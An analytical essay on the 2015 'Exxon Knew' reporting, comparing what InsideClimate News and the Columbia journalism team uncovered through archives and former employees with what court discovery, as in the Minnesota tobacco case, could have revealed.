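# The 2015 "Exxon Knew" reporting: what journalists exposed without court discovery, what they missed, and whether the method works for AI developers

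## The 2015 stories and what discovery would have added

"Exxon Knew" is the popular name for reporting from the autumn of 2015 on what the American oil company Exxon had learned about global warming and what it later told the public. Two teams worked separately. InsideClimate News (now Inside Climate News), a small nonprofit news site, began publishing a nine-part series on 16 September. A team from Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism published its first article in the Los Angeles Times on 9 October. Neither team could legally compel Exxon to hand over documents or answer questions.

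The central claim of the 2015 stories is that Exxon began serious climate research in the late 1970s, got results that agreed with mainstream science, and then, from about 1989, publicly stressed doubt about that science while opposing limits on fossil fuel emissions.

### The reporters, the companies and the dates

Banerjee, Song and colleagues (2015), in *Exxon*, describe their series as a history based on interviews with former employees and on internal company memos, letters, reports and presentations. According to the site's own prize entry, the Online Journalism Awards' *Exxon* (2016), the work took eight months and half the staff. The Columbia reporters were mostly recent graduates on a fellowship, working with Susanne Rust, who taught at the school, according to Columbia Magazine's *What Exxon Knew*. They spent about a year on the subject before publishing their first article, the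 Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic*. Muckraker Farm's *Exxon* (2015) dates their second, the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research*, to 23 October.

The prize entry calls the Columbia team "completely independent" and treats its articles as corroboration. That is fair to the reporting but slightly overstates how independent the evidence was. Some of the papers the Columbia team used had already appeared in the InsideClimate News series, and a memo cited by both teams counts as only one source. Both teams also received money from Rockefeller philanthropies, as the Rockefeller Family Fund acknowledged in The New York Review of Books.

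Exxon and Mobil were separate oil companies until they merged into ExxonMobil in 1999 (International Business Times, *Exxon Arctic Drilling Benefitting From Global Warming*, 2015), so it would be unfair to blame Exxon for what Mobil published before then. Imperial Oil is a Canadian company of which ExxonMobil owned about 70% in 2015. Its Arctic research team reported its findings to Exxon's headquarters, so those findings count as something Exxon knew.

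The opening articles of the series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints, begin in July 1977, when James Black, a senior company scientist, told Exxon's top executives that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet and could eventually endanger humanity. In August 1979 Exxon fitted a supertanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. In 1980 it assembled a team of climate modellers. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who headed theoretical sciences at the company's research laboratories, reported a clear scientific consensus that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Cohen recommended publication, and Exxon's researchers published at least three peer-reviewed papers in 1983 and 1984. Then oil prices collapsed, and the company cut its staff deeply, including many climate researchers.

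Exxon's public position shifted after June 1988, when NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. In 1990 Exxon's board opposed a shareholder's proposal to cut carbon dioxide emissions, citing "great scientific uncertainties". In 1997 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the world had time to understand the issue better before acting. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company did not publicly concede again until 2007 that the climate was changing and that fossil fuels were largely responsible.

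The date cannot be given more precisely than "about 1989". Banerjee told a radio programme from WNYC Studios that Exxon was a leading figure in the Global Climate Coalition, an industry alliance against emission limits, when the coalition formed in 1989. The Columbia team reported that Exxon joined in 1992. In the same interview, two days after the series began, Banerjee said that "something happened between 86 and 89, and we don't have that information". The Columbia team partly filled this gap with archived papers from 1988 and 1989, in which managers recommended stressing uncertainty, but its article does not describe how the directors responded. In the summer of 2016 Banerjee told Beth Daley of *SEJournal*, an environmental journalists' magazine, that her team's reporting had still not revealed who chose the public line, when, why, or after what internal debate.

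ExxonMobil did not contest the first half of the claim. Its spokesman Richard Keil wrote to InsideClimate News that the scientists' conclusions had always been "solidly within the mainstream of the consensus scientific opinion of the day". It disputed the second half. Another spokesman, Alan Jeffers, told the Columbia team that the archived documents reflect "a balanced approach to communicating the risk of climate change". Whether that is true depends on what managers and directors intended, which is the hardest thing for a reporter without legal power to establish.

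### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. It is one form of compelled disclosure, which means any legally forced release of records. Before discovery can begin, a plaintiff must file a complaint that describes a harm, explains how the defendant caused it and shows that the court has jurisdiction (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*).

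Each side then sends the other written requests. A party can presumptively get all the relevant information its opponent holds, "so long as the requesting party knows how to ask for it", according to *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide for federal judges. That condition matters in practice. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) describes the lawsuit that the state of Minnesota and a health insurer brought against the cigarette makers in 1994. Walburn was one of the plaintiffs' lawyers and tells the story as a victory. The companies objected to almost every request, and their lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health".

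In discovery, the company that receives a request searches its own files, and the other side has to guess what is in them. It took Minnesota's lawyers sixteen months and eight trial court orders to get the indexes that the cigarette companies' lawyers had already made of the companies' documents. With the indexes, they could ask for particular documents.

Before a company hands over documents, its lawyers remove whatever they think is covered by privilege, the right to withhold certain records, chiefly communications with lawyers. A judge settles disputes. In Minnesota, the plaintiffs suspected that the companies were routing scientific research through their lawyers to hide it, and the courts eventually ordered the release of about 40,000 documents for which the companies had claimed privilege. The courts found that many of these were science, not legal advice. Others lost their protection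 under a rule that lifts privilege from records of an ongoing crime or fraud. One was a 1955 survey of studies linking smoking and lung cancer, which had been in a lawyer's files for forty years.

The remaining documents go to the other side, a step lawyers call production. They include a lot of irrelevant material along with the evidence, and Walburn's team read through thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. If a party refuses to produce documents, the judge can order it to comply and punish disobedience as contempt of court.

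Lawyers also question witnesses in depositions, where the witness answers under oath outside the courtroom and a court reporter takes down every word. They can reach people who are not parties to the case by serving a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. A witness can still sometimes refuse to answer. When Minnesota's lawyers asked Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, about a handwritten note that mentioned destroying letters, he invoked the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

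A protective order is a court order that limits what a party must produce or who may see it. The side that wants one must show good cause, though in large cases judges often sign a blanket order that lets each side mark its own documents confidential and leaves disputes about particular documents for later. If the case reaches trial, lawyers can put the documents in front of witnesses. When cigarette executives testified in Minnesota that smoking was not addictive, the plaintiffs could show the jury internal documents in which industry scientists had admitted that it was.

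### Obtaining a record is not publishing it

A lawyer may obtain a damning memo in discovery and hold it for years without the public knowing about it. Parties once filed discovery material with the court, where anyone could ask to read it. They now usually keep it themselves, and Reagan notes that neither the public nor the press has a right to material that stays out of the court file. A strong presumption of public access applies to evidence that a judge admits at trial, but many cases settle before then.

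Courts have applied this rule to newspapers. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a small religious group had sued two newspapers for defamation, and the newspapers used discovery to demand the group's financial and membership records. The trial judge ordered the group to identify its donors from the previous five years and barred the newspapers from publishing what they received. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban but said the newspapers could print the same facts if they found them by other means. A reporter can therefore publish a memo found in a library even if a court has barred her from publishing the copy she received in discovery.

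The Minnesota papers became public because the 1998 settlement required the companies to place them in two depositories and keep them open to the public for ten years, according to the UCSF Library, which keeps the main tobacco archive. A wider settlement with 46 states that year also required the American companies to put their documents on websites.

### What a reporter can do instead

A reporter can ask questions, read documents, persuade people to talk, and publish. Asking is the weakest of these methods because people can refuse to answer. Keil answered written questions before the first InsideClimate News article, then told the site he would answer no more. The Columbia team tried to find out what happened when Duane LeVine, Exxon's manager of science and strategy development, briefed the board in 1989. LeVine and the company declined to comment, as did one of the six living directors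 from that board. The reporters could not reach the other five. In a lawsuit over the same events, a lawyer could have subpoenaed LeVine and all six directors.

Reading documents worked much better. Banerjee recalled searching on a whim through the transcript of a 1979 congressional hearing on climate change for anyone connected with Exxon. She found Henry Shaw, the scientist who led the company's early carbon dioxide work, and a search for his name led to a published paper about the supertanker. "Conversations led to people, those people's names led us to documents," Banerjee said in The Spark's *Exposing the oil giant 'working at the forefront of climate denial'*. Public archives and former employees supplied most of the rest. The team still needed those employees after it had the papers. "We knew documents were not enough," Banerjee told the National Press Foundation.

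Reporters have the advantage in publishing because they don't need a judge's approval or proof of a legal injury, and they can work quickly. InsideClimate News went from a staff meeting in January 2015 to its first article in September, whereas Minnesota's document fight lasted four years. An article may also prompt legal action, as this one did when New York's attorney general subpoenaed Exxon within weeks. Neither reporters nor litigants could have filled some gaps in 2015, because Black had died in 1988 and Shaw in 2003.

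### Why discovery is the yardstick

The tobacco cases show how much more court discovery can uncover than a leak. In 1994 a whistleblower leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Walburn counts about 4,000 pages, while Gordon (1998), in *INTERNET DOCUMENTS...how tobacco documents are spreading*, puts the collection that reached the researcher Stanton Glantz at 10,000. Minnesota's lawsuit then produced about 35 million pages, the same figure Hirschhorn gives in *The Tobacco Industry Documents* for what became public in 1998. That is about 3,500 times the higher count for the leak.

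Page counts overstate the advantage of discovery, since Minnesota's lawyers copied only one or two percent of the 35 million pages they received at the Minneapolis depository. But even one percent is 350,000 pages, while InsideClimate News described the internal Exxon papers it obtained as hundreds of pages.

The comparison with tobacco fits Exxon only in part. Banerjee doubted how far it went because Exxon had published its climate research, while the cigarette makers buried theirs. When a company publishes its science, a reporter can use the journals to establish most of what its researchers believed, and discovery adds detail. Discovery would have added far more about the years from 1986 to 1989, provided the papers survived and somebody had grounds to sue. It would have produced minutes, drafts, letters between managers, and sworn answers from the people involved.

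The value of a piece of evidence depends on the question it is meant to answer. A laboratory report can prove that a scientist understood the danger without proving that a director ever read it. A newspaper advertisement proves what the company told readers, but not who approved the wording. It therefore helps to ask separately what the company knew, who decided what to say, and what the company said in public.

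## Company records in public archives

In the first months of 2015, InsideClimate News reporters looked into Exxon along with Shell, BP, Chevron, the coal company Peabody and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the American oil industry's trade association. A tip narrowed the search, according to InsideClimate News' *How We Got the Exxon Story*. Michael MacCracken, a scientist who had long helped run federal climate research programmes, told one of the reporters that Exxon's scientists had worked with the government on climate as far back as the early 1980s and had published papers with academics. Many oil companies might have had someone following climate science in the 1990s, but that was unusual in the early 1980s.

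### From a hearing transcript to a supertanker

In March a journalist sent round a link to the record of a 1980 congressional hearing on climate change. Banerjee searched the file for each oil company's name and found nothing until she typed "Exxon". That search turned up Henry Shaw of Exxon Research and Engineering in Linden, New Jersey. He was listed among the people, nearly all scientists, who had drafted a report on the effects of climate change after a week-long conference in Annapolis, Maryland, in April 1979. The hearing file included their report.

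The American Association for the Advancement of Science had organised the conference, so the reporters went to the association's archives in Washington, where they learned that Exxon was the only company with an employee taking part. They then searched the web for Shaw and found a peer-reviewed paper by Shaw and three co-authors about carbon dioxide readings taken aboard an Exxon supertanker on its route from the Gulf of Mexico to the Persian Gulf. The work began in 1979, earlier than anything MacCracken had mentioned, and using a supertanker was a much bigger commitment than helping academics with their models.

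So far the reporters had used sources Exxon didn't control: a hearing record, a learned society's files and a journal article. These showed what the company had done, but not why. To learn its reasons, the reporters had to find the paper's three surviving authors, one of whom, Ed Garvey, had been Shaw's closest assistant. Garvey told them that Exxon expected legislation on greenhouse gases and wanted policymakers to take the company seriously when the time came. An internal communications plan from 1980, which the Senate Budget Committee later quoted, supports his memory. In it, Exxon's staff called the research significant because future public decisions "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion".

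Garvey led the team to other former employees, and the reporters searched more archives, including those at the University of Texas and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. InsideClimate News wrote in the series that it had hundreds of pages of internal Exxon papers, but gave the figure as thousands in its account of how it got the story. Many of the papers date from 1977 to 1986.

A cautious sentence in a 1980 memo could be ordinary scientific caution or an early sign of the doubt that Exxon later promoted, and a reader can't tell which from the memo alone. Two of the reporters, Lisa Song and Jack Cushman, therefore spent months asking scientists who had worked on climate since the 1970s whether Exxon's questions and hesitations were normal for the time. They concluded that the company was squarely in the scientific mainstream from 1978 to 1986.

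Banerjee could follow Shaw's trail because Exxon's scientists went to conferences and published. If another company had studied the problem quietly, or only through its trade association, her search would have missed it. The reporters wisely added "as far as we could tell" to their claim that no other American company had done anything similar. API had a task force on carbon dioxide and climate from 1979 to 1983, with several oil companies as members.

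### Who chose the papers in Texas and Calgary

The Columbia team also started from a tip, to Steve Coll, the dean of the journalism school, who had written a long book about ExxonMobil. The tip was to look at the company's research into how climate change would affect its business. The students found that ExxonMobil and its Canadian subsidiary had each set up an archive years before. They "simply turned up", Coll said, and spent many weeks going through boxes, as Folkenflik reported in *ExxonMobil, Columbia University Clash Over Student Journalists' Reports* (2015).

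The companies donated both archives. In 2004 ExxonMobil gave the Briscoe Center for American History, at the University of Texas at Austin, more than 4 million documents and 1.5 million photographs, according to the university's KBH Energy Center. Most of that material is Mobil's. A catalogue entry, the American Institute of Physics' *ExxonMobil records*, traces it to a "historical file" that Mobil's public affairs department was already keeping in the early 1950s. Mobil set up a proper archive programme only in 1995, and Exxon and Mobil combined their collections after the 1999 merger. The cataloguers call the collection an incomplete record because company staff had kept the papers for their possible use to the business.

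Imperial Oil gave its papers to the Glenbow Museum in Calgary in 2006. They filled roughly 2,000 feet of shelving and covered the company's history from the 1880s onward. Imperial Oil (2006) valued the whole gift at $4.0 million, including $1.7 million in cash, which implies a value of about $2.3 million for the papers. Of the cash, $1.2 million was for looking after the papers and keeping them accessible. Imperial's chairman, Tim Hearn, said the company wanted to highlight the importance of energy in the building of Canada.

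Nobody leaked these papers. The companies chose what to donate from what their employees had chosen to file. UT Austin (2015) was advertising the Texas collection on its energy website on 25 August 2015, three weeks before the first InsideClimate News story, yet the collection contained the most damaging Exxon papers of the late 1980s. Either nobody at ExxonMobil read those papers closely before 2004, or somebody did and saw nothing wrong with them.

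An archive's one real advantage over discovery is that a reader can open any box and find documents she would never have thought to request, while litigants get only what they know to ask for. But she can't tell whether a missing memo was never written, was thrown away, or is still at headquarters, whereas in discovery a judge can order the company to look for it.

The Texas collection is also so large that one person spending a minute on each document would need about 33 years of full-time work to get through it. The Columbia reporters reviewed hundreds of documents from the two archives.

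### The Arctic research

The first result was the Los Angeles Times article of 9 October, *What Exxon knew about global warming’s impact on the Arctic*. Its main figure is Ken Croasdale, Imperial's senior ice researcher. From 1986 until he left the company in 1992, Croasdale led a team in Calgary that studied how a warmer Arctic would affect Imperial's operations and costs. The research mattered to Imperial because by the early 1990s it had drilled two dozen exploratory wells in the Canadian part of the Beaufort Sea, north of Yukon and the Northwest Territories. The drilling was so expensive that low oil prices had made the company cut it back.

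The team used general circulation models, which are computer simulations of the planet's climate, from the Canadian Climate Centre and NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, along with data from a report by Canada's environment ministry. It examined how the Beaufort Sea would change if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled, which the models predicted would happen by 2050. The team concluded that the open-water season, when companies can drill and explore, would grow from about two months to three and possibly five. In 1992 Croasdale said that a longer season could cut the costs of exploratory drilling and construction by 30% to 50%. He told an audience that year that, for companies working in the Beaufort Sea, a warmer climate "can only help lower exploration and development costs".

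The team also noted that, in a warmer climate, higher seas and bigger waves could damage drilling platforms and artificial islands, and thawing ground could buckle under pipelines and buildings. Imperial hired a geographer, Stephen Lonergan of McMaster University, to study the area around a 540-mile pipeline from Norman Wells, a remote town in the Northwest Territories. Lonergan ran several models and told the company to expect large repair bills. He recalled that managers were disappointed to get a range of possibilities when they wanted instructions. One engineer just wanted to know what would happen to the permafrost under the pipeline. Derick Nixon, a member of Croasdale's team, was studying that problem in his spare time. In a 1991 conference paper, he warned that recently finished northern structures had no allowance for a warming climate.

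The Los Angeles Times was too generous in calling the forecast of a longer season "spot on". Croasdale's team was describing a world with twice as much carbon dioxide, and in 2015 the atmosphere was well short of that. The newspaper's only supporting figure, a season 79 days longer than in 1979, was for the Chukchi Sea off Alaska, the next sea to the west. The forecast was certainly right that the season would lengthen. Mark Serreze of the National Snow and Ice Data Center told the reporters that the Beaufort had lost a great deal of ice and that its open-water season had lengthened significantly. *Assessment Report on the Potential Effects of Climate Change* (2013), a study of oil and gas work in the Beaufort, likewise found that the ice was getting thinner and the older ice was disappearing. Neither Serreze nor the report gave a length for the Beaufort season that could be checked against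 the forecast of "three and possibly five" months.

The story was powerful because Exxon's internal work contrasted with what its leaders were saying. In 1990 the board told shareholders that "the facts today and the projection of future effects are very unclear". In 1999 Lee Raymond, who had been chief executive for some years, told the annual meeting that projections of the future climate were based on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, on sheer speculation". Croasdale's team had been using such models to plan for the company.

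### How much was hidden

Croasdale, however, had announced his findings in public. The article's quotations from his working years come from two talks, one to an engineering conference in 1991 and one to academics and government researchers in 1992. *Climate Fraud 101*, a list of 101 documents from the advocacy group Center for Climate Integrity, places the 1992 talk at a Canada–U.S. symposium. A library record for *Impacts of climate change on resource management in the north*, a 276-page volume of proceedings that anyone could buy for 25 Canadian dollars, describes what is almost certainly the same meeting, held in Whitehorse, Yukon, from 12 to 14 May 1992. The speakers covered sea ice and offshore petroleum operations, among other subjects. A year later the Canadian government published a bilingual summary of the same problem, *Impacts of climatic change on the Beaufort sea-ice regime*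 (1993), by McGillivray, Agnew and colleagues.

On 14 October 2015, five days after the article appeared, Croasdale wrote to a colleague that "everything she quoted was in the public record" but that the reporter had put a negative spin on it. He also wrote that he was in "damage control mode" with ExxonMobil, so he had a reason to play the story down. House Oversight Committee Democrats released the email, among other papers, after their committee had subpoenaed more than 2 million pages from oil companies and trade associations, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn’t Dispute The Findings*. Some of the best evidence for the company's side therefore came out through compelled disclosure.

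Croasdale also complained that the reporter, Sara Jerving, told him she was researching the history of Arctic operations and never mentioned the project's real subject. ExxonMobil went further and accused her of posing as an Arctic researcher. Coll checked her emails and found that she had consistently identified herself as a journalist, according to InsideClimate News' *Columbia Dean Issues Forceful Defense Against Exxon's Misconduct Allegations*. The papers from the House committee support Coll's finding. They include a diary entry, copied out by another engineer, Dan Masterson, about his meeting with Jerving in March 2015, in which he calls her a postgraduate student in journalism. But Masterson also wrote that she never mentioned the article or the group behind it, which is consistent with Croasdale's complaint.

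The public record does show a company applying different standards to the same science, but the gap in the early 1990s is smaller than the article suggests. Croasdale advised Imperial not to base investment decisions on the longer season because he thought the science was still uncertain, and Exxon's board told shareholders something similar in 1990. He did advise Imperial to plan for the possible damage, but engineers guard against many things they don't expect to happen. Alan Jeffers, the ExxonMobil spokesman, said that climate change was just one of many scenarios the researchers considered.

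Raymond's 1999 remark is harder to defend. The board had called future effects unclear, whereas Raymond entirely dismissed models that the company's own researchers had thought good enough to use. But he was speaking seven years after Croasdale had left, and the article does not establish that he had ever heard of the Calgary work. Croasdale's team reported its findings to Exxon's headquarters in Houston and New Jersey, but the reporters could not trace them any further.

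### The papers of 1988 and 1989

The Columbia team's second article, on 23 October, drew on the Texas collection and on interviews, and came closer to the people who decided what Exxon would say. In August 1988 a public affairs manager drafted a memo called "The Greenhouse Effect". Most of it is an analysis that acknowledges scientific agreement on the role of fossil fuels. Near the end, under what he called the "Exxon Position", the manager recommended that the company "Emphasize the uncertainty". Joseph Carlson, a retired public affairs manager who had helped draft the position, spoke to the reporters about the period.

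The other important paper is a copy of Duane LeVine's 1989 presentation to the board. LeVine told the directors that fossil fuels were the main source of the extra carbon dioxide and that scientists generally agreed it could warm the planet by 2.7°F to 8.1°F (1.5°C to 4.5°C) by the middle of the next century, "with generally negative consequences". He then explained why he thought regulation might come before then.

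LeVine compared greenhouse gases to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments had agreed to phase out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. He thought that agreement might never have happened without one "critical event", the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which gave environmentalists the proof they needed to rouse the public. In his view, the hot, dry American summer of 1988 could have the same effect for greenhouse gases. But he argued that fossil fuels would be much harder to replace than CFCs, and that people who said the world could not wait might bring about "irreversible and costly Draconian steps". He recommended that Exxon tell the public that more science was needed before acting, and stress what restrictions would cost.

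Brian Flannery, the company's in-house climate expert, expressed the same worry in an internal newsletter that year, writing that the impact of regulation on the company "will come sooner … than from climate change itself". According to the Los Angeles Times, Exxon's scientists and managers began in 1989 to brief employees at all levels on the policy side of the issue, and LeVine's talk to the board was part of that effort.

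ExxonMobil attacked this reading in its letter of complaint to Columbia. Kenneth Cohen, its vice president for public affairs, wrote that the reporters had wilfully misread a scientist's presentation as a plan to mislead people. Coll granted that LeVine opened the presentation by warning how uncertain the science was. But he replied that LeVine then listed many things Exxon's scientists could estimate reliably, including future levels of carbon dioxide, and that the company publicly described the science as much less certain. Coll concluded that Cohen disputed none of the article's facts and only wanted them "interpreted differently". ExxonMobil told Quartz that it stood by its letter (*A Columbia University dean says ExxonMobil’s ethics allegations against the school*).

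I think the papers show that Coll has the stronger argument, but by a smaller margin than the article's headline implies.

The range that LeVine gave the directors reflected real scientific uncertainty, since the top figure is three times the bottom one. "Emphasize the uncertainty" could mean truthfully stressing the width of that range or leaving out what the company's scientists did know. The two papers, a draft and the text of a talk, also record only what two managers recommended. Exxon's statements to shareholders the next year match the advice, but minutes of the board's discussion would be much stronger evidence that the directors had taken it.

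### Building for higher seas

On 31 December the team extended the argument to the rest of the industry in the Los Angeles Times' *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (2015). The reporters looked for and found several engineering projects in which oil companies had allowed for climate change when they belonged, or would soon belong, to groups that questioned it.

| Project | Companies | Allowance for climate change | Where the companies disclosed it |
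|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea gas platform, 1989 | Shell | Deck raised by one or two metres, from 30 | Shell's own announcement |
| Europipe, a gas pipeline to Germany, 1994 | Statoil, Shell, Exxon, Conoco, Total and others | Protection against more frequent storms | A document for European authorities |
| Sable gas field, Nova Scotia, mid-1990s | Mobil, Shell, Imperial | Half a metre of higher water over 25 years | Design specifications and an environmental assessment for the Canadian government |
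| Mackenzie Delta gas project, early 2000s | Imperial | Warming included in design calculations | Public hearings |

The contrast between engineering plans and public statements was sharpest at Mobil. A year after its engineers designed the Sable project, and a few weeks before the 1997 climate talks in Kyoto, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" in newspaper advertisements.

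The Sable figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Mobil's engineers allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise in 25 years, or 20 millimetres a year. That is roughly thirteen times the historical rate the same newspaper had reported in October, which was 0.06 inches, or about 1.5 millimetres, a year. The allowance makes sense as a safety margin but would have been far too high as a forecast. Yet the article ends by saying that the sea off Nova Scotia is rising as the engineers "originally forecast".

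The companies also had reasons to mention climate change that had little to do with what they believed. Romke Bijker, a Dutch engineer who helped write the Europipe specifications, said the allowance was partly meant to persuade the German authorities to approve the pipeline. The engineers called climate change a "most uncertain parameter". By the early 2000s the Canadian government required companies to consider it.

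William O'Keefe, who had chaired the Global Climate Coalition, told the reporters that this was not inconsistent, because companies always plan for a range of outcomes. That is a good answer to the charge that the companies secretly knew what would happen, but a weaker one to the narrower charge that they treated an uncertain risk as a reason to spend money on their own platforms while telling the public that the same uncertainty was a reason to wait. They could reply that raising a deck by a metre costs far less than cutting a country's emissions. O'Keefe says the coalition made this argument about costs, but Mobil's advertisement put the uncertainty of the science first.

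### What later searchers found

The Columbia team had not gone through all of Imperial's papers in Calgary. The papers had been open since 2006, but nobody had ever fully examined them, according to The Intercept's *Imperial Oil, Canada’s Exxon Subsidiary, Ignored Its Own Climate Change Research*. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, sent researchers in late 2015, and they returned many times over several years. InsideClimate News used some of the papers in a 2016 story on oil sands. About four years after the first Los Angeles Times articles, DeSmog and the Climate Investigations Center, another advocacy group, put more than 300 of the documents online in searchable form. Until then, readers could not check how the newspaper had used the Imperial papers, because it had not published them, as ClimateFiles' *Introduction to the Imperial Oil Archival Document Collection*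 points out.

One of the finds was a review of environmental protection from about 1980, in which Imperial's environmental protection coordinator wrote that there was "no doubt" that burning more fossil fuel was aggravating the potential problem of carbon dioxide. DeSmog's *New Documents Reveal Exxon-owned Canadian Oil Giant's Shifting Climate Change PR* reports that Imperial sent the review to Exxon's offices in the United States and Europe. This shows the subsidiary passing on what it knew to its parent company, although Exxon already knew of the problem by 1977, when James Black briefed its top executives. DeSmog also emphasized a 1970 brochure with a table that lists carbon dioxide as an air pollutant. The listing matters for arguments about regulation, but it is poor evidence that anybody at Imperial was thinking about the climate.

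According to the Climate Investigations Center's *Overview of Imperial Oil Document Archive Published on ClimateFiles.com*, Exxon cut its climate research budget from $900,000 a year to $150,000 in the mid-1980s, but papers from 1990 and 1991 show that Imperial was still working on the subject because the Canadian government was drawing up an environmental plan. Imperial commissioned the economics firm DRI/McGraw Hill to compare taxes on energy and carbon. Only one, at $200 per tonne of carbon, came close to holding Canada's emissions steady. That equals about $55 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of the gas.

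Another Imperial paper, from 1991, states that the fate of the sea ice "will largely determine how Imperial operates in the Arctic", and that the models projected the Beaufort Sea would stay open for longer. Croasdale's conclusion was therefore part of the company's plans for its own research, as well as something he presented at conferences.

The clearest reversal in the collection is between two Imperial texts seven years apart. In an April 1991 discussion paper, the company acknowledged an "emerging scientific consensus" and noted that many governments thought it too risky to wait for more research. In 1998 its chief executive, Robert Peterson, wrote in the company magazine that there was "absolutely no agreement among climatologists" on whether the planet was getting warmer. Scientific agreement had not weakened in the meantime. But the 1991 paper may not have been secret. ClimateFiles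 calls several of the discussion papers "more public looking" and could not establish how widely Imperial had distributed them. An Imperial spokesperson told The Intercept that the documents reflected the conversations of the time about an evolving science.

The Climate Investigations Center is a campaigning organization that reads nearly every document in the harshest way, but it acknowledges that Imperial's research papers from before 1990 have relatively little about climate change. Through the 1980s the company's staff worried more about acid rain.

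Other searchers went further back and found that much of the early material had been in print all along. The Center for Climate Integrity's list starts in 1957 with a paper by H. R. Brannon of Humble Oil, later part of Exxon, on how carbon from fossil fuels was diluting the radioactive carbon in the air and oceans. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller spoke about the future of energy at an API symposium. In 1965, the year a presidential panel reported on pollution, API's president, Frank Ikard, gave a speech to the industry. The Stanford Research Institute's report on atmospheric pollutants followed in 1968.

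The center introduces the list by claiming that major oil companies have known since 1957 that fossil fuels posed significant risks to humanity. Brannon's paper is weak support for that claim, because measuring where carbon goes is not the same as predicting harm. The two speeches are better evidence that industry leaders had heard about the problem, but they don't show whether those leaders believed it. The stronger evidence of belief came by subpoena. In a joint report with House investigators, the Senate Budget Committee found that the companies did not dispute internally that they had understood the link between fossil fuels and climate change since at least the 1960s.

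For the 1980s, the list includes minutes of API's climate task force from 1980, an API report on climate models from 1982, and a 1983 article in an internal Mobil newsletter on whether burning fossil fuels was affecting the world's climate. The Mobil article helps fill a gap in the 2015 stories, which included little about what Mobil knew before the merger. The list also includes a confidential Shell report on the greenhouse effect from 1988 and confidential Shell planning scenarios from 1989. In 1989, however, Shell also publicly announced the change to its North Sea platform, and The New York Times covered it, so outside critics could have learned a good deal about Shell's thinking from a newspaper.

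### What the archives did not hold

Better searching would have found most of this sooner. The Imperial papers had been open for nine years when the Columbia reporters arrived, and Teller's and Ikard's speeches were half a century old. Both teams were small and had limited time, eight months for InsideClimate News and about a year for the Columbia reporters, so they can hardly be blamed for leaving boxes unopened.

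Further searching has not established when Exxon changed course. In September 2015 Banerjee placed the change between 1986 and 1989. The Climate Investigations Center, which had the Imperial papers, could say only that it seems to have happened "some time between 1988 and 1993". Unread papers in Texas may hold part of the answer, but that collection came mostly from Mobil's public affairs files, so it is unlikely to contain the private deliberations of Exxon's directors.

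The archives also held little about what the company did with its scientists' warnings. ExxonMobil declined to tell the Columbia team what steps it had taken in the Arctic. Flannery said that much of the shoring up of buildings and pipelines was done as routine maintenance, which would leave few papers with "climate" in the title.

An archive also stops growing when the donor stops giving it records. The collection at the Briscoe Center ends in 2004, so researchers there could not have found the internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained in 2023, which date from Rex Tillerson's years as chief executive, 2006 to 2016. Those documents show executives still raising doubts among themselves about the dangers of climate change after the company had publicly conceded that fossil fuels contribute to it, according to Michigan Public's *Exxon minimized climate change internally after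 conceding that fossil fuels cause it* (2023).

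## Former employees and the papers they kept

InsideClimate News went looking for whistleblowers. Its publisher, David Sassoon, had met Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, at a journalism conference in autumn 2014. Ellsberg had urged reporters to find people who would talk about energy companies and climate denial. When Sassoon took the idea to his staff, it "landed with a thud", according to InsideClimate News. Most of the sources they eventually found were retired Exxon scientists who were still proud of the company.

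### How one witness led to the next

The tip from MacCracken, the federal scientist, and then the tanker paper had brought the reporters to Ed Garvey, who had worked on the ship. Garvey led them to former colleagues, who suggested others.

The series quotes Richard Werthamer, who was Shaw's boss in 1980 and 1981, and Morrel Cohen, a senior scientist at the company's research arm from 1981 to 1996. The reporters spoke to Taro Takahashi of Columbia, who had worked with Exxon on the tanker study, and Martin Hoffert of New York University, who had worked with it on climate models. They also found Steve Knisely, a summer intern in 1979, who had calculated that the industry might have to leave 80% of its recoverable reserves in the ground to keep carbon dioxide from doubling.

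The former employees could supply context missing from the papers. James Black had briefed the Management Committee, for example. Werthamer told the reporters that this meant the chairman, the president and the senior vice presidents, and that they gave time only to matters affecting the whole corporation. Without that explanation, a reader could easily mistake the briefing for a routine technical talk.

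Sometimes a document confirmed an unlikely memory. Garvey (2019), in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee by Dr. Edward A. Garvey*, recalled a plan to measure carbon isotopes in vintage wines from as early as the 1850s. The isotopes would have helped to distinguish fossil-fuel carbon from carbon released by clearing forests. Exxon never carried out the plan, but in a May 1979 letter the head of the Energy Department's carbon dioxide programme congratulated the company on choosing aged wine.

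Other memories had nothing to support them. Knisely thought that the vice president who ordered the report wanted a reason to invest in alternative energy, but he was guessing at another man's motives. InsideClimate News also had to correct the vice president's rank, an important correction in a story about how high in the company the knowledge went. He worked for Exxon Research and Engineering, the research subsidiary, and was not a senior vice president of the parent corporation.

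### Where the papers came from

Inside Climate News has given two figures for its internal Exxon papers, hundreds of pages and thousands, which may conflict less than they seem to. Its first article, *Exxon’s Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels’ Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*, describes hundreds of pages of internal documents and, separately, thousands of documents from archives. The later account may combine the two, or it may count papers that arrived after the first article. The lower figure is safer to use.

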